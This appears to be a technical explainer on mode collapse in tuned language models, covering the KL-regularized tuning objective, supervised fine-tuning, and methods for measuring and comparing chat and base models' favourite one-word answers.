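Each value in the middle column is the starting probability cubed, then divided by the sum of the cubes. Oak's cube is 0.064 and the sum is 0.08875, which gives 0.72. In the last column, baobab's 0.05 is multiplied by exp(3), or about 20, which gives 1.004. The other four trees still add up to 0.95, so baobab's share is 1.004 / 1.954, or 0.51.

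The middle column shows sharpening. The last column shows reordering: baobab moves from last to first, while the other four trees keep their relative probabilities, with oak still 1.6 times as likely as maple.

At β = 0.1, the bonus is only 0.3, which corresponds to raters choosing baobab over oak 57% of the time. Baobab would become as likely as oak at a bonus of β ln 8, or 2.08β, because the starting model named oak eight times as often. Entropy hardly falls with a bonus of 3β, but doubling it to 6β would raise baobab's share to 96%. A bonus like this could come from raters who enjoy an unusual answer, or from a reward model that has learned raters' preferences slightly inaccurately.

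Both effects can occur together. With an exponent of 3 and a bonus of 3β, baobab's share would be less than 3%, because the typicality bias has made oak's lead much larger. Baobab would then need a bonus of more than 6β to match oak's share.

### Why a better algorithm does not help

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that under common settings the training objective itself causes mode collapse. Researchers often blame the training algorithm instead, for example because it explores too few answers. The objective defines a target distribution, and successful training moves the model towards it. If the target is concentrated on a few answers, even a perfect algorithm will produce a model that is too.

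One such setting is a small β. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of 0.001, at which even tiny differences in reward effectively leave a single answer. The other is equal rewards for all correct answers, which are common when a program does the scoring. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their proportions relative to each other don't change, whatever β is. If the starting model named oak eight times as often as baobab, the ideal tuned model does too.

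Rewarding answers equally preserves any existing concentration among them without adding to it. For example, a reward of 1 for any tree and 0 for anything else would ideally remove only the answers that are not trees. If a model names oak much more often relative to other trees after tuning, then either the rewards favoured oak or the training did not reach its target.

Some researchers have tried to keep more variety by reversing the KL divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's answers, so the penalty for dropping an answer is limited. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, and the penalty becomes infinite if the tuned model gives any of them zero probability. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with forward KL produced several styles of solution to a problem, while reverse KL produced one. GX-Chen and colleagues found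 that switching to forward KL alone did not work in their experiments. The infinite penalty keeps every answer possible, but an answer's probability can still be so low that the model almost never gives it.

None of these objectives penalizes a model for repeating itself, because the reward model scores each answer separately. If "oak" and "elm" have the same reward, 1,000 answers of "oak" receive the same total reward as 500 of each. The KL penalty doesn't discourage repetition itself either. A model that starts out answering "oak" 99% of the time could move to 100% with a penalty of only 0.01β.

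To reward variety, developers have to change how they score answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that asks the model for several distinct answers at once and counts how many are correct. When there is only one correct answer and the model gives only one answer, this is the same as the usual reward. GX-Chen and colleagues still score single answers but raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives. In the tree example, bonuses of 1.39β for willow and 2.08β for baobab would make both as likely as oak.

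### Supervised fine-tuning without any reward

Supervised fine-tuning concentrates answers differently. It minimises −ln *t* for each example answer, where *t* is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose one example pairs the prompt "Name a tree" with the answer "oak", and each tree is a single token. The network computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. One training step changes each score in proportion to the token's target probability minus its current one. The target is 1 for oak and 0 for everything else. If the model currently gives oak 0.40, maple 0.25 and pine 0.20, oak's score rises in proportion to 0.60, while maple's falls in proportion to 0.25 and pine's in proportion to 0.20.

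Maple was a good answer, but the example gave a different one. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that supervised fine-tuning considers only the answers in the data and disregards other plausible ones. If each prompt has just one example answer, the model fits the data best by giving that answer a probability of 1. *SED-SFT* (2026) adds that models converge on the example answer quickly, though at some tokens there is no useful variety to lose.

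When supervised fine-tuning uses several example answers to the same prompt, the ideal solution reproduces their proportions. If the answer is oak in 60 examples, maple in 30 and pine in 10, the model should give those answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. This solution does not depend on the model's starting probabilities, whereas the solution for preference tuning always does. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make a rare answer common without rewarding it, as long as the answer is common in the examples.

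A small set of examples can be narrow even when the people who wrote it would give varied answers. In the starting distribution above, two independent answers match with probability 0.275. If five people answer with those same probabilities, and a model learns the proportions of their five answers exactly, two of the model's answers will match with probability 0.42 on average. Skobelev and colleagues show mathematically that random variation between small samples always pushes a model towards repetition. Another term in their analysis can reduce repetition, for instance when the starting model is more varied than the people it is learning from.

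Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, identify two causes of narrowing: the model learns the dominant patterns in a small dataset and neglects the rare ones, and it forgets some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned models from several families, including three that had only been pretrained, and found that the range of outputs narrowed. A training objective modified to give more weight to poorly predicted tokens and avoid overconfidence produced more varied output, which supports their explanation.

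Few fine-tuning sets contain many requests to name a tree, so any narrowing has to spread from other prompts. Dierking and colleagues show that preferences can spread this way. They fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always with answers from one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all the questions kept out of training, including those about work and family, two areas the training questions did not cover. They also leaned that way when they answered in their own words. Because the training examples were deliberately one-sided, the experiment does not show how strongly an ordinary fine-tuning set would affect the choice of a tree.

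### Where real training departs from the optimum

Preference tuning normally starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' formula combines two probabilities as if they came from the same model, but the KL penalty is defined relative to the fine-tuned model, while the measure of typicality comes from the base model. When the two models differ, the solution is the fine-tuned model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β.

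Suppose that supervised fine-tuning had swapped oak and maple, so that maple had 0.40 and oak 0.25. With α/β = 2, preference tuning would make oak the most likely answer again at 54%, with maple at 34%. Typicality bias can therefore restore the base model's most likely answer after supervised fine-tuning has displaced it. Someone who compared only the models before and after preference tuning would see the order change, even though the final order matched the base model's.

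How probabilities change during training also matters, because developers stop after a limited number of updates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse these changes when training maximises average reward. In their equation, the update to each answer's score is its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. So common answers get larger updates than rare ones with the same reward.

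A model asked to name a tree might say "oak" 40% of the time, "maple" 20% and something that is not a tree 40%. If either tree earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.6 and each tree has an advantage of 0.4. Each answer's update is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.16 for oak and 0.08 for maple. By the time the share of wrong answers has fallen to 1%, the equation gives oak 88% and maple 11%. The ratio of oak to maple has grown from 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1, although their rewards were always equal.

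Sinha and colleagues say that even equal rewards lead to collapse, but this happens only if some other answers earn less. If every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. They also describe the KL penalty as merely opposing the collapse, but in the exact solution it fixes the final ratio of oak to maple at the original 2 to 1. When β is small, training may stop before the penalty has restored that ratio. *The Choice of Divergence* notes that some current methods have no KL penalty. Any mixture of equally rewarded trees is then optimal, so the training path alone determines which mixture the model ends up with.

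In an experiment on a grid with four equally good regions, Sinha and colleagues found that a standard algorithm, GRPO, put most of the probability on one region. They then divided each reward by the share of attempts that reached the same outcome. If eight of ten attempts produce "oak" and one produces "maple", a reward of 1 becomes 1.25 for each "oak" and 10 for "maple". With this change, the algorithm found all four regions.

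The exact solution also assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that raises the reward on one can alter the answers to another. *ECHO* (2026) describes an extreme case in Olmo models, where preference tuning had shifted the network's final internal state in a common direction. This raised the probability of the same tokens in many contexts until the output collapsed. Removing half of the shift helped, but suppressing the most favoured token did not, because a rare Cyrillic token took its place. The models' accuracy at ranking pairs of held-out responses stayed between 93% and 96% in every run, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the collapse.

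## Measuring what a chat model names first

A developer can detect a collapse in short answers by asking the same questions many times and counting the replies. The six steps are choosing categories with many valid answers, fixing the wording, asking each question in a new conversation, repeating it, reducing the replies to comparable answers, and computing the modal share and entropy. A careless choice at almost any step can change which answer is most common. The October 2026 version of Parikh's One-Word Census is a good example to learn from because Parikh published every prompt and reply and tested many of these choices.

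### The procedure

A category needs many valid answers, because otherwise a narrow distribution shows only that there were few options. Of Parikh's 96 prompts, 95 ask for a member of a category, such as trees, cheeses, hats, vices or smells. The other, "Pick a word", allows almost any answer.

Every model received identical prompts, each ending with "Reply with one word only". There was no system prompt (text that a developer places before the user's message to set a model's role or rules).

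Every question started a new conversation, so no model could vary its answers based on earlier ones, as the tuned models did in West and Potts's test.

Parikh asked each question eight times at a temperature of 1. With 105 models from more than twenty laboratories, this took about 80,000 requests. Parikh sent them all through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies running the models.

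The next step is to turn the replies into answers a program can count. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), a later study with the same prompts, lists the rules. The program discards any reasoning text, takes the first line that contains an answer, converts it to lowercase, removes punctuation, and keeps the last word, so "A common color is blue" becomes "blue". It joins names such as "golden retriever" into one word. It drops replies that are longer than 15 words or contain no answer. It then merges plurals and spelling variants, using a list that reviewers checked by hand because words with similar spellings, such as "serenity" and "serendipity", can be different answers. Of 72,192 replies from 94 models, only 83 gave no usable answer.

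Merging synonyms can change the modal answer. Suppose 100 requests for a piece of furniture produce "chair" 45 times, "sofa" 30 times and "couch" 25 times. The modal answer is chair if sofa and couch are counted separately, but sofa, with 55%, if they are merged. Psychologists have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues merged bike with bicycle but kept couch and sofa apart, and Banks and Connell published their norms in two versions, one with synonyms merged and one with every original word. Publishing both versions is probably safest for models too. The merging rule has to be the same for every model in a comparison.

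The last step is to calculate the modal share and entropy of the answers. If a model names oak in six of eight replies, and maple and pine in one each, its modal share is 75% and its entropy is 1.06 bits. The share of replies that the program dropped should be reported with these figures.

### One model's answers and the whole field's

Parikh's best-known figures, including the 95% for oak, pool the answers of all 105 models. For "Pick a word", 46% of usable answers (372 of 816) were "serendipity", although the models produced 122 different words. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers from the 87 models from major laboratories were at least as concentrated as those from the full set, so small or unusual models did not cause the concentration.

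Models that didn't give the most popular answer usually gave the second most popular one. Parikh found that Tesla made up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison, and mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup.

A share pooled across models does not show how narrow each model is. If half the models always said "oak" and the other half always said "pine", the pooled entropy would be 1 bit, even though no single model varied its answer. Comparing a chat model with its base model therefore requires the chat model's own distribution.

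In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave ten tasks to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times each. For one model answering one question in one language, the median modal share was 71% and the median entropy was 1.00 bit. Most of the tasks asked for something "random", such as a random animal, so these figures do not apply directly to "Name a tree". They do suggest that a typical model's own answers vary little, even when the prompt invites variety.

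### A score for agreement with other models

Parikh also scored how far each model's answers depart from everyone else's. The surprisal of an answer is −log₂ of its probability, so an answer with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits. Parikh took the probability from the other models' answers to the same question, with a small adjustment:

surprisal = −log₂ ((*n* + 1) / (*N* + *V*))

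Here *n* is the number of times the other models gave that answer, *N* is the total number of answers they gave, and *V* is the number of different answers to the question. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. A model's overall score is the average over its answers.

A single unusual answer in eight can greatly raise a model's score for a question. A model that answered "serendipity" in all eight runs of "Pick a word" has an average surprisal of 1.35 bits, because the other models gave that word in 364 of 808 answers, an adjusted probability of 365/930, or 0.39. A word that no other model gave has an adjusted probability of 1/930 and a surprisal of 9.86 bits. If one of the model's eight answers had been such a word, its average would have been 2.41 bits.

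Across all the questions, scores ranged from 1.00 bit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. The scores depend on which other models are in the comparison, but the ranking hardly changes. When Parikh rescored each model with related models left out of the comparison, the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the old one. Newer releases gave more conventional answers in four of the six major model lines, but no overall trend remained after Parikh separated small models from flagships.

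A model can have high surprisal even when its answers vary little. If it answered "baobab" every time, it would have an entropy of zero and a very high surprisal. Modal share and entropy are the main measures for comparing a chat model with a base model. Surprisal is useful afterwards, for finding out whether a favourite is peculiar to one model or common to most.

### How much eight runs can resolve

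Eight runs are enough to reveal a strong favourite but not to measure its share. Suppose that a model answers "oak" all eight times. If the true probability were only 69%, this would still happen about once in twenty tries, so a cautious reader can conclude only that oak's share is probably above 69%. More runs raise that limit and make it harder to miss a less common answer:

| Runs | Lower limit on the true share if every answer is "oak" (95% confidence) | Chance of never seeing an answer with a true share of 5% |
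|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 66% |
| 20 | 86% | 36% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |
| 200 | 98.5% | less than 0.01% |

The modal answer is even harder to identify when the top two answers are close. If a model names oak 60% of the time and pine 40%, oak will lead in only 59% of eight-run samples. Pine will lead in 17%, and the rest will be ties. With a lead this small, showing that tuning changed the modal answer from pine to oak takes far more than eight runs.

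Small samples also make entropy look too low. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, explain why: the usual estimate puts the observed shares into the entropy formula, and any answer that did not happen to appear counts for nothing. The invented distribution with four trees has a true entropy of 1.75 bits, but eight runs would give an average estimate of 1.43. The Miller–Madow correction, which *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applies to samples of five, adds

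(*K* − 1) / (2*m*)

nats, where *K* is the number of different answers seen and *m* is the number of runs. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. In the tree example, it raises the average estimate to 1.63 bits, which is better but still low.

This bias affects base models more than chat models, because wider distributions have more answers for a small sample to miss. Eight runs cannot give an estimate above 3 bits, even if the base model's true entropy is 5 bits. A comparison based on a few runs therefore tends to understate how much tuning narrowed the answers.

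The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of the total probability of answers not yet seen. It is the number of answers that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If eight runs produce "oak" five times and three other trees once each, the estimate is 3/8, so the sample is clearly too small. McCabe and Huang developed a more elaborate estimate of this probability. In their simulations with ten samples, it had the lowest average error of the methods compared whenever there were more possible answers than samples.

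The simplest remedy is to ask each question more times, since one-word answers are cheap: Bruckner collected 326,047 replies for $34.44. Another option is to screen with a few runs and then retest the interesting cases with more. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, ran each question four times and found 144 cases where a model gave the same answer every time although most other models preferred something else. Parikh then repeated each of those questions 20 times, and the median share of replies giving the favoured answer was 90%. Most of the favourites were therefore real, but the four-run screen had made them look slightly stronger than they were.

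An average over many questions is more reliable than the result for a single question. Each model in the census gave about 768 answers in all, which is enough to distinguish Claude Opus 4.5 (90% interval 0.86 to 1.15 bits) from Phi-4 (4.90 to 5.69). Models next to each other in the ranking usually have overlapping intervals, and Parikh advises against drawing conclusions from their order.

The 816 pooled answers to "Pick a word" are not independent, because each model supplied up to eight of them. The standard error on the 46% for "serendipity" would be about 2 percentage points if the answers were independent, and about 5 if each model gave the same answer every time.

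### Comparison with people

Oak's 95% would be less remarkable if nearly everyone named oak too. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with the first answers of American undergraduates, from norms that Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average modal share over 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
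| Average number of answers with a share above 5% | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| "Oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| "Tomato" for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| "United States" for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The models may have had a good reason to leave out tomato, which is botanically a fruit, but there is no similar reason to leave out orange. One of the two exceptions was marginal, since 33% of people and 32% of model answers gave "doctor" as an occupation. The other was "country", where most of the students named their own, the United States. Models named it only twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others, presumably because a model has no home country to think of first.

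The students had 30 seconds to list as many members of a category as they could, while the models had to give a single word. As *Category Exemplar Production Norms for Hong Kong Cantonese* explains, the human figure is the number of people who gave an answer first, divided by the number who gave any answer. Someone who expects to write a whole list may put less thought into the first item than someone who may name only one.

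The students also gave one first answer each, whereas each model gave up to eight, so Parikh repeated the comparison using only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The gap did not shrink. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, and the two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given, so the models' answers fell mostly within the human range but covered only a small part of it.

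The choice of categories somewhat exaggerates the models' concentration. Their average modal share was 69% in the 20 shared categories, but the median over all 96 was 58%. The age of the norms also affects the comparison. Banks and Connell point out that the four dances Americans named most were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969, but ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop by 2004. On the other hand, students are a fairly uniform group, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, widening the gap between people and models.

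People and models can be compared on more closely matched tasks. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compares lists of animals from models with lists from 82 people, and samples the length of each model's list from the lengths of the human lists. The first items of such lists would be a fairer counterpart to the human norms. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people and models completed the same analogies, and the modal answers made up 64% of the human responses and 85% of the models'. Some completions of an analogy are better than others, so some of the models' extra agreement may just be accuracy, but the difference is in the same direction.

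### Wording and the one-word limit

Small changes to a prompt can turn a narrow category into a varied one. When Parikh asked models to "Name a gemstone", the answers were diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%), one of the most even distributions in the census. With the wording of the human norms, "a precious stone", diamond took 88%. A researcher who tried only one wording would have reached a conclusion about gemstones that depended on a synonym. For this reason, Parikh used the exact wording of the norms for the six categories where it differed, though only with the 44 models of an earlier version of the census. A comparison between a base model and its chat model should also use several wordings and report the results for each.

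Instructing the model to reply in one word makes answers easy to count, but it also favours one-word answers. Parikh notes that in categories of names, it favours the most famous one-word name. With "Name a painter", for example, it gives Picasso an advantage over van Gogh, regardless of how readily the model would otherwise name each. Running these categories again without the limit would show how much the limit adds to a favourite's lead.

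### Requests for JSON

Software often asks a model to reply in JSON, a text format programs can read easily. Parikh gave 31 of the prompts to 44 models, four times each, replacing the one-word instruction with a request for JSON. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most popular answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. In the other three, the original top answer had a relatively small share. For example, butterfly replaced ant as the top insect, and ant had only 43% before the change.

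Across all the models together, asking for JSON looks like sharpening, but individual models could change their answers completely. In 20 runs per format, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never named "cerulean" as a colour in ordinary chat but named it every time in JSON. When asked for a fruit, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both answered "mango" in every chat run. In JSON, Terra switched to "apple" in every run, while Fable 5 still answered "mango" in 19 of 20. A model's favourite answer in one format may therefore not be its favourite in another.

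A hidden drop in temperature would not explain the result, because it would have made each model repeat itself more, and the number of different answers per run fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. Forcing the output to be valid JSON added little to the effect of asking for JSON.

Asking for XML narrowed the answers about as much as asking for JSON. Asking for YAML or CSV had no reliable effect over all the prompts, and asking for square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh thinks that training in tool use is the main cause, because JSON and XML are the formats in which models learn to deliver answers. That is plausible, but it cannot be the only cause, since YAML and CSV also raised the share of "serendipity". Parikh also tried only one wording for each format, and the gemstone result shows how much wording can matter.

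When a model fails to follow a requested format, its broken replies can look like variety. IBM's Granite produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and its broken replies raised its surprisal by 1.49 bits. Parikh therefore compared formats using only models that followed them at least 90% of the time.

### Reasoning and temperature

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, so the final answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. Providers often turn this on by default. In 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, Parikh found an average surprisal of 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off. The default made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models.

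The default settings are suitable for measuring what users see, but turning reasoning off is better for comparing a chat model with a base model, which normally answers straight away. Bruckner turned reasoning off throughout and excluded models that reasoned anyway.

Providers may also ignore the temperature a user requests. To check, Parikh reran the questions at a temperature of 0, which should make each model give the same answer nearly every time. On 47 of the 105 routes (a route is a model as OpenRouter delivers it), the answers stayed as varied as before. These routes included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

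The true number of routes that ignore the temperature setting may be somewhat lower. Parikh counted a route as obeying the setting only if the number of different answers per run fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. Claude Opus 4.5 gave only about 1.2 different answers per question in eight runs at the normal setting, so that number could hardly fall. The setting hardly matters for a model that repeats itself this much. For other models, repeating the questions at temperature 0 is a simple way to test whether the setting works. If the spread of answers does not change, nobody outside the company knows what temperature produced them, and the measured entropy describes the whole service, including whatever settings the provider chose.

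### Unusual favourites and wide sampling

A model can depart from the usual answers because it has an unusual favourite or because it samples widely. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese in all eight runs, although most other models preferred something else. WizardLM-2, an older open model, gave many unusual answers too, but they kept changing. To separate the two cases, Parikh scored each model a second time using only its most frequent answer to each question:

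| Model | Different answers per run | Surprisal of all answers (bits) | Surprisal of the most frequent answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 | 50% | 3.04 | 1.95 |
| Mistral Nemo | 42% | 3.10 | 1.98 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 1.19 | 1.08 |

The lowest possible value in the first column of figures is 12.5%, for a model that gives the same answer in all eight runs. The scores for WizardLM-2 and Mistral Nemo fall by more than one bit in the last column because their most frequent answers are much more ordinary than their full range of answers. Fable 5's score doesn't fall, because its unusual answers are also its most frequent ones.

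The runs at temperature 0 support the same conclusion. WizardLM-2 fell to 0.94 bits, which made it the most conventional model. Phi-4's score fell from 5.30 to 3.32, but it was still the least conventional.

Wide sampling can produce a rare tree in one run of eight while oak remains the model's most common answer, so a single rare answer needs no special explanation. If a model names the same rare tree every time, its most common answer differs from that of most models, and the source of that answer is worth tracing. Eight runs are usually enough to tell these two cases apart, but the 20-run retest is a better guide for anything in between.

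### Identifying a model from its answers

A model's favourite answers are stable and distinctive enough to help identify it. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then attributed new sets of answers to the model most likely to have produced them. Forty one-word answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Much of the identifying information is in the less frequent answers. In a comparison of methods on 66 of the questions, matching answers against each model's favourites alone reached 76% accuracy, while using the full counts reached 92%.

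The models' favourite answers also changed little over time. When Parikh questioned 14 of the models again, weeks to three months later, their favourites matched the earlier ones on 89% of questions. Two halves of the same day's answers matched on 84%, though each half contained fewer runs. The retest therefore showed no sign of drift beyond ordinary sampling noise.

Added instructions change the answers. A system prompt containing only "You are a helpful assistant" lowered identification by 6 to 9 percentage points, and one that gave the model a name and a friendly character lowered it by 9 to 16. Even with an empty system prompt, researchers cannot be sure that the model sees only their question. For the question "What is today's date?", xAI billed 1,247 input tokens for Grok 4.7, while the bill for GPT-4o showed 12. Most of the excess came from a cache, so the same hidden text preceded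 every question. Nobody outside xAI can read that text or say how it affects which tree the model names.

Sometimes a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises. Parikh tested 96 endpoints, each of them one provider's version of an open model, and 92 gave answers that best fitted the advertised model. One of the other four was advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers fitted Google's Gemma 4. It also gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. On the day of the test, four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick went to that endpoint. A researcher comparing Maverick with its base model that day could have mistaken the difference between two companies' models for an effect of tuning. Sending every request to one named provider and comparing its token counts with other providers' would have exposed the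 problem before the analysis began.

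## Getting a comparable answer from the base model

A base model continues text, so it often doesn't name a tree when the prompt is "Name a tree". These continuations can make it look far more varied than the chat model. Parikh sampled base models as plain completions, and notes that they differ from their fine-tuned versions partly because the fine-tuned versions had learned to answer at all.

Even a usable answer can be misleading. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that a base model might follow the word "Answer" with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake, because textbooks contain such passages. They are concerned with reasoning tests, and the problem matters less for trees, since almost any document that answers the question will name a real tree. But the same logic implies that a base model has a different recall distribution for trees for each kind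 of document the prompt could have come from, so the result depends on the choice of prompt.

### Ways to ask

Researchers mostly use one of four frames:

| Frame | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | "Here is the name of a tree:" | Adds the least to the question | Many continuations are unusable or hard to parse |
| Question and answer | "Question: Name a tree. Answer:" | Keeps the chat model's wording | Suggests a quiz, which may favour stock answers |
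| A few examples | Three answered questions about other categories, then the tree question | Makes the format clear | The examples can influence the answer |
| Assistant-style opening | "Sure! Happy to help. Here is the name of a tree:" | Closest to the chat model's situation | May bring in a chat model's habits |

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base the chat template, the set of markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's, and got gibberish. They switched to a plain instruction to answer the question, but warn that their comparison then mixed the effect of post-training with that of the template. They suggest that giving the base model examples in a matching format would make the comparison cleaner.

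In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), base models given five examples often answered and then kept writing more questions and answers. For one-word answers, cutting each reply at the first line break fixes this.

The chat model's prompt matters too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tests how closely models' answers match a distribution they are asked to sample from, such as a fair coin. It compares 200 answers with the stated distribution using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With three examples, the Qwen2.5 base model averaged 0.203, while the tuned model with its chat template averaged 0.540. In a separate run, both models got the same three-example prompt,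 so only the weights differed, and they averaged 0.198 and 0.459. The gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.26, which suggests that the template accounted for nearly a quarter of the original gap. For Olmo 2 after supervised fine-tuning, the template made almost no difference (0.321 with it, 0.317 without).

Other evidence suggests that tuned models are narrowest in their usual role. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct the same replies to read in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no chat template. Its predictions were most confident in the assistant's turn. A chat model may therefore look more varied when completing plain text than it does to its users.

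Giving both models an identical prompt isolates the effect of the change in weights, while giving the chat model its own template shows what users get. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did both, testing base and tuned models with the same completion prompt and then retesting the 21 tuned models with a template suited to each.

### Three prompts for a metaphor

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how much a prompt alone can narrow a base model's answers. They asked three base models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, and recorded each metaphor's "vehicle", the thing its topic is compared to, such as the river in "time is a river". Each model wrote 100 metaphors per topic for each prompt style, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 30 tokens.

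The plain prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", with the topic changed as needed. The assistant-style prompt put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words. The third prompt listed three well-known metaphors (life as a journey, love as a battlefield, anger as a fire) before "time is".

With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. With the assistant-style opening, it called time a river in 87% of samples. These were the most common vehicles after that opening:

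| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Time is an extreme case. For the other four topics, the top vehicle took between 16% and 56%, and typically about a third.

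Fortier and colleagues also compared the meanings of whole answers. In all three models, answers were most similar with the assistant-style opening, and the example metaphors also made them more similar. Qwen3 needed less guidance than the other two.

The plain prompt's completions were probably less varied than they look. Many did not have the form "nostalgia is a" followed by a noun. Llama, for example, called nostalgia "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother". The program that extracted vehicles was unreliable on such sentences, so some of the apparent variety could come from parsing errors. The researchers treat these irregular completions as a sign of diversity, which is only partly justified. Even so, the plain prompt's completions for time converged somewhat.

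The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Fortier and colleagues repeated the time prompt with other sets of three metaphors:

| Vehicles in the examples | River | Thief | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollercoaster, drug, storm (familiar) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Journey, garden, microwave (mixed) | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Library, garden, kettle (less familiar) | 27% | 2% | 71% |

The model seems to have picked up how conventional the examples were. It did not simply copy them, since none of their vehicles became a common answer. Examples about nature also moved the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. So the same kind of prompt could give "river" a share of 27% or 82%, depending on the examples, and neither figure represents the base model better than the other.

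### Latent preference or borrowed habit

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is already latent in base models and that post-training reveals and amplifies it. Their four-word assistant-style opening supports this because it doesn't hint at a river. The experiment in which Yang and colleagues inserted words into a base model's output is harder to interpret, because those words came from a tuned model and could have reflected some of that model's choices.

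But "Sure! Happy to help." is also a strong clue about what kind of text comes next. If the pretraining data included conversations with chat models, the base model may have learned to continue such an opening as a chat model would. The base model would still have learned "River" in pretraining, but it could have learned it from the output of a chat model that another company had post-trained. Citing the 87% as evidence that chat models get their favourites from human writing would then be circular.

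The results with familiar examples count against this second reading, because "river" reached 82% without any assistant phrase. They do not rule it out, since a model could have learned from chat models which metaphors go together. A better test would use a base model trained before chat assistants became common, or replace the opening with a friendly reply from a human librarian.

The assistant-style opening does not reliably predict which answer a model will favour after tuning. When Fortier and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the Llama model on data that contained none of these five topics, its favourite vehicle matched the one from the assistant-style prompt for only two of them, time and doubt. The opening is therefore more useful as an extra test of what a base model can be led to do than as the baseline. A prompt with examples from other categories makes a better baseline, provided the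 examples mix common and unusual answers. Three examples as obvious as "rose" for a flower could push the model towards an equally obvious answer, such as "oak" for a tree.

### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading the model's probabilities directly. For each category, Parikh took a list of about six answers popular among chat models and computed the probability each model gave to each one. Parikh prompted the base models with a question-and-answer frame and the tuned models with a chat turn, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. This method produced the earlier finding that base models often rank the chat models' favourite first.

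The method depends less on how well the model follows instructions, because the model doesn't have to produce a usable answer. The method also measures rare answers better, because a sample can easily miss them.

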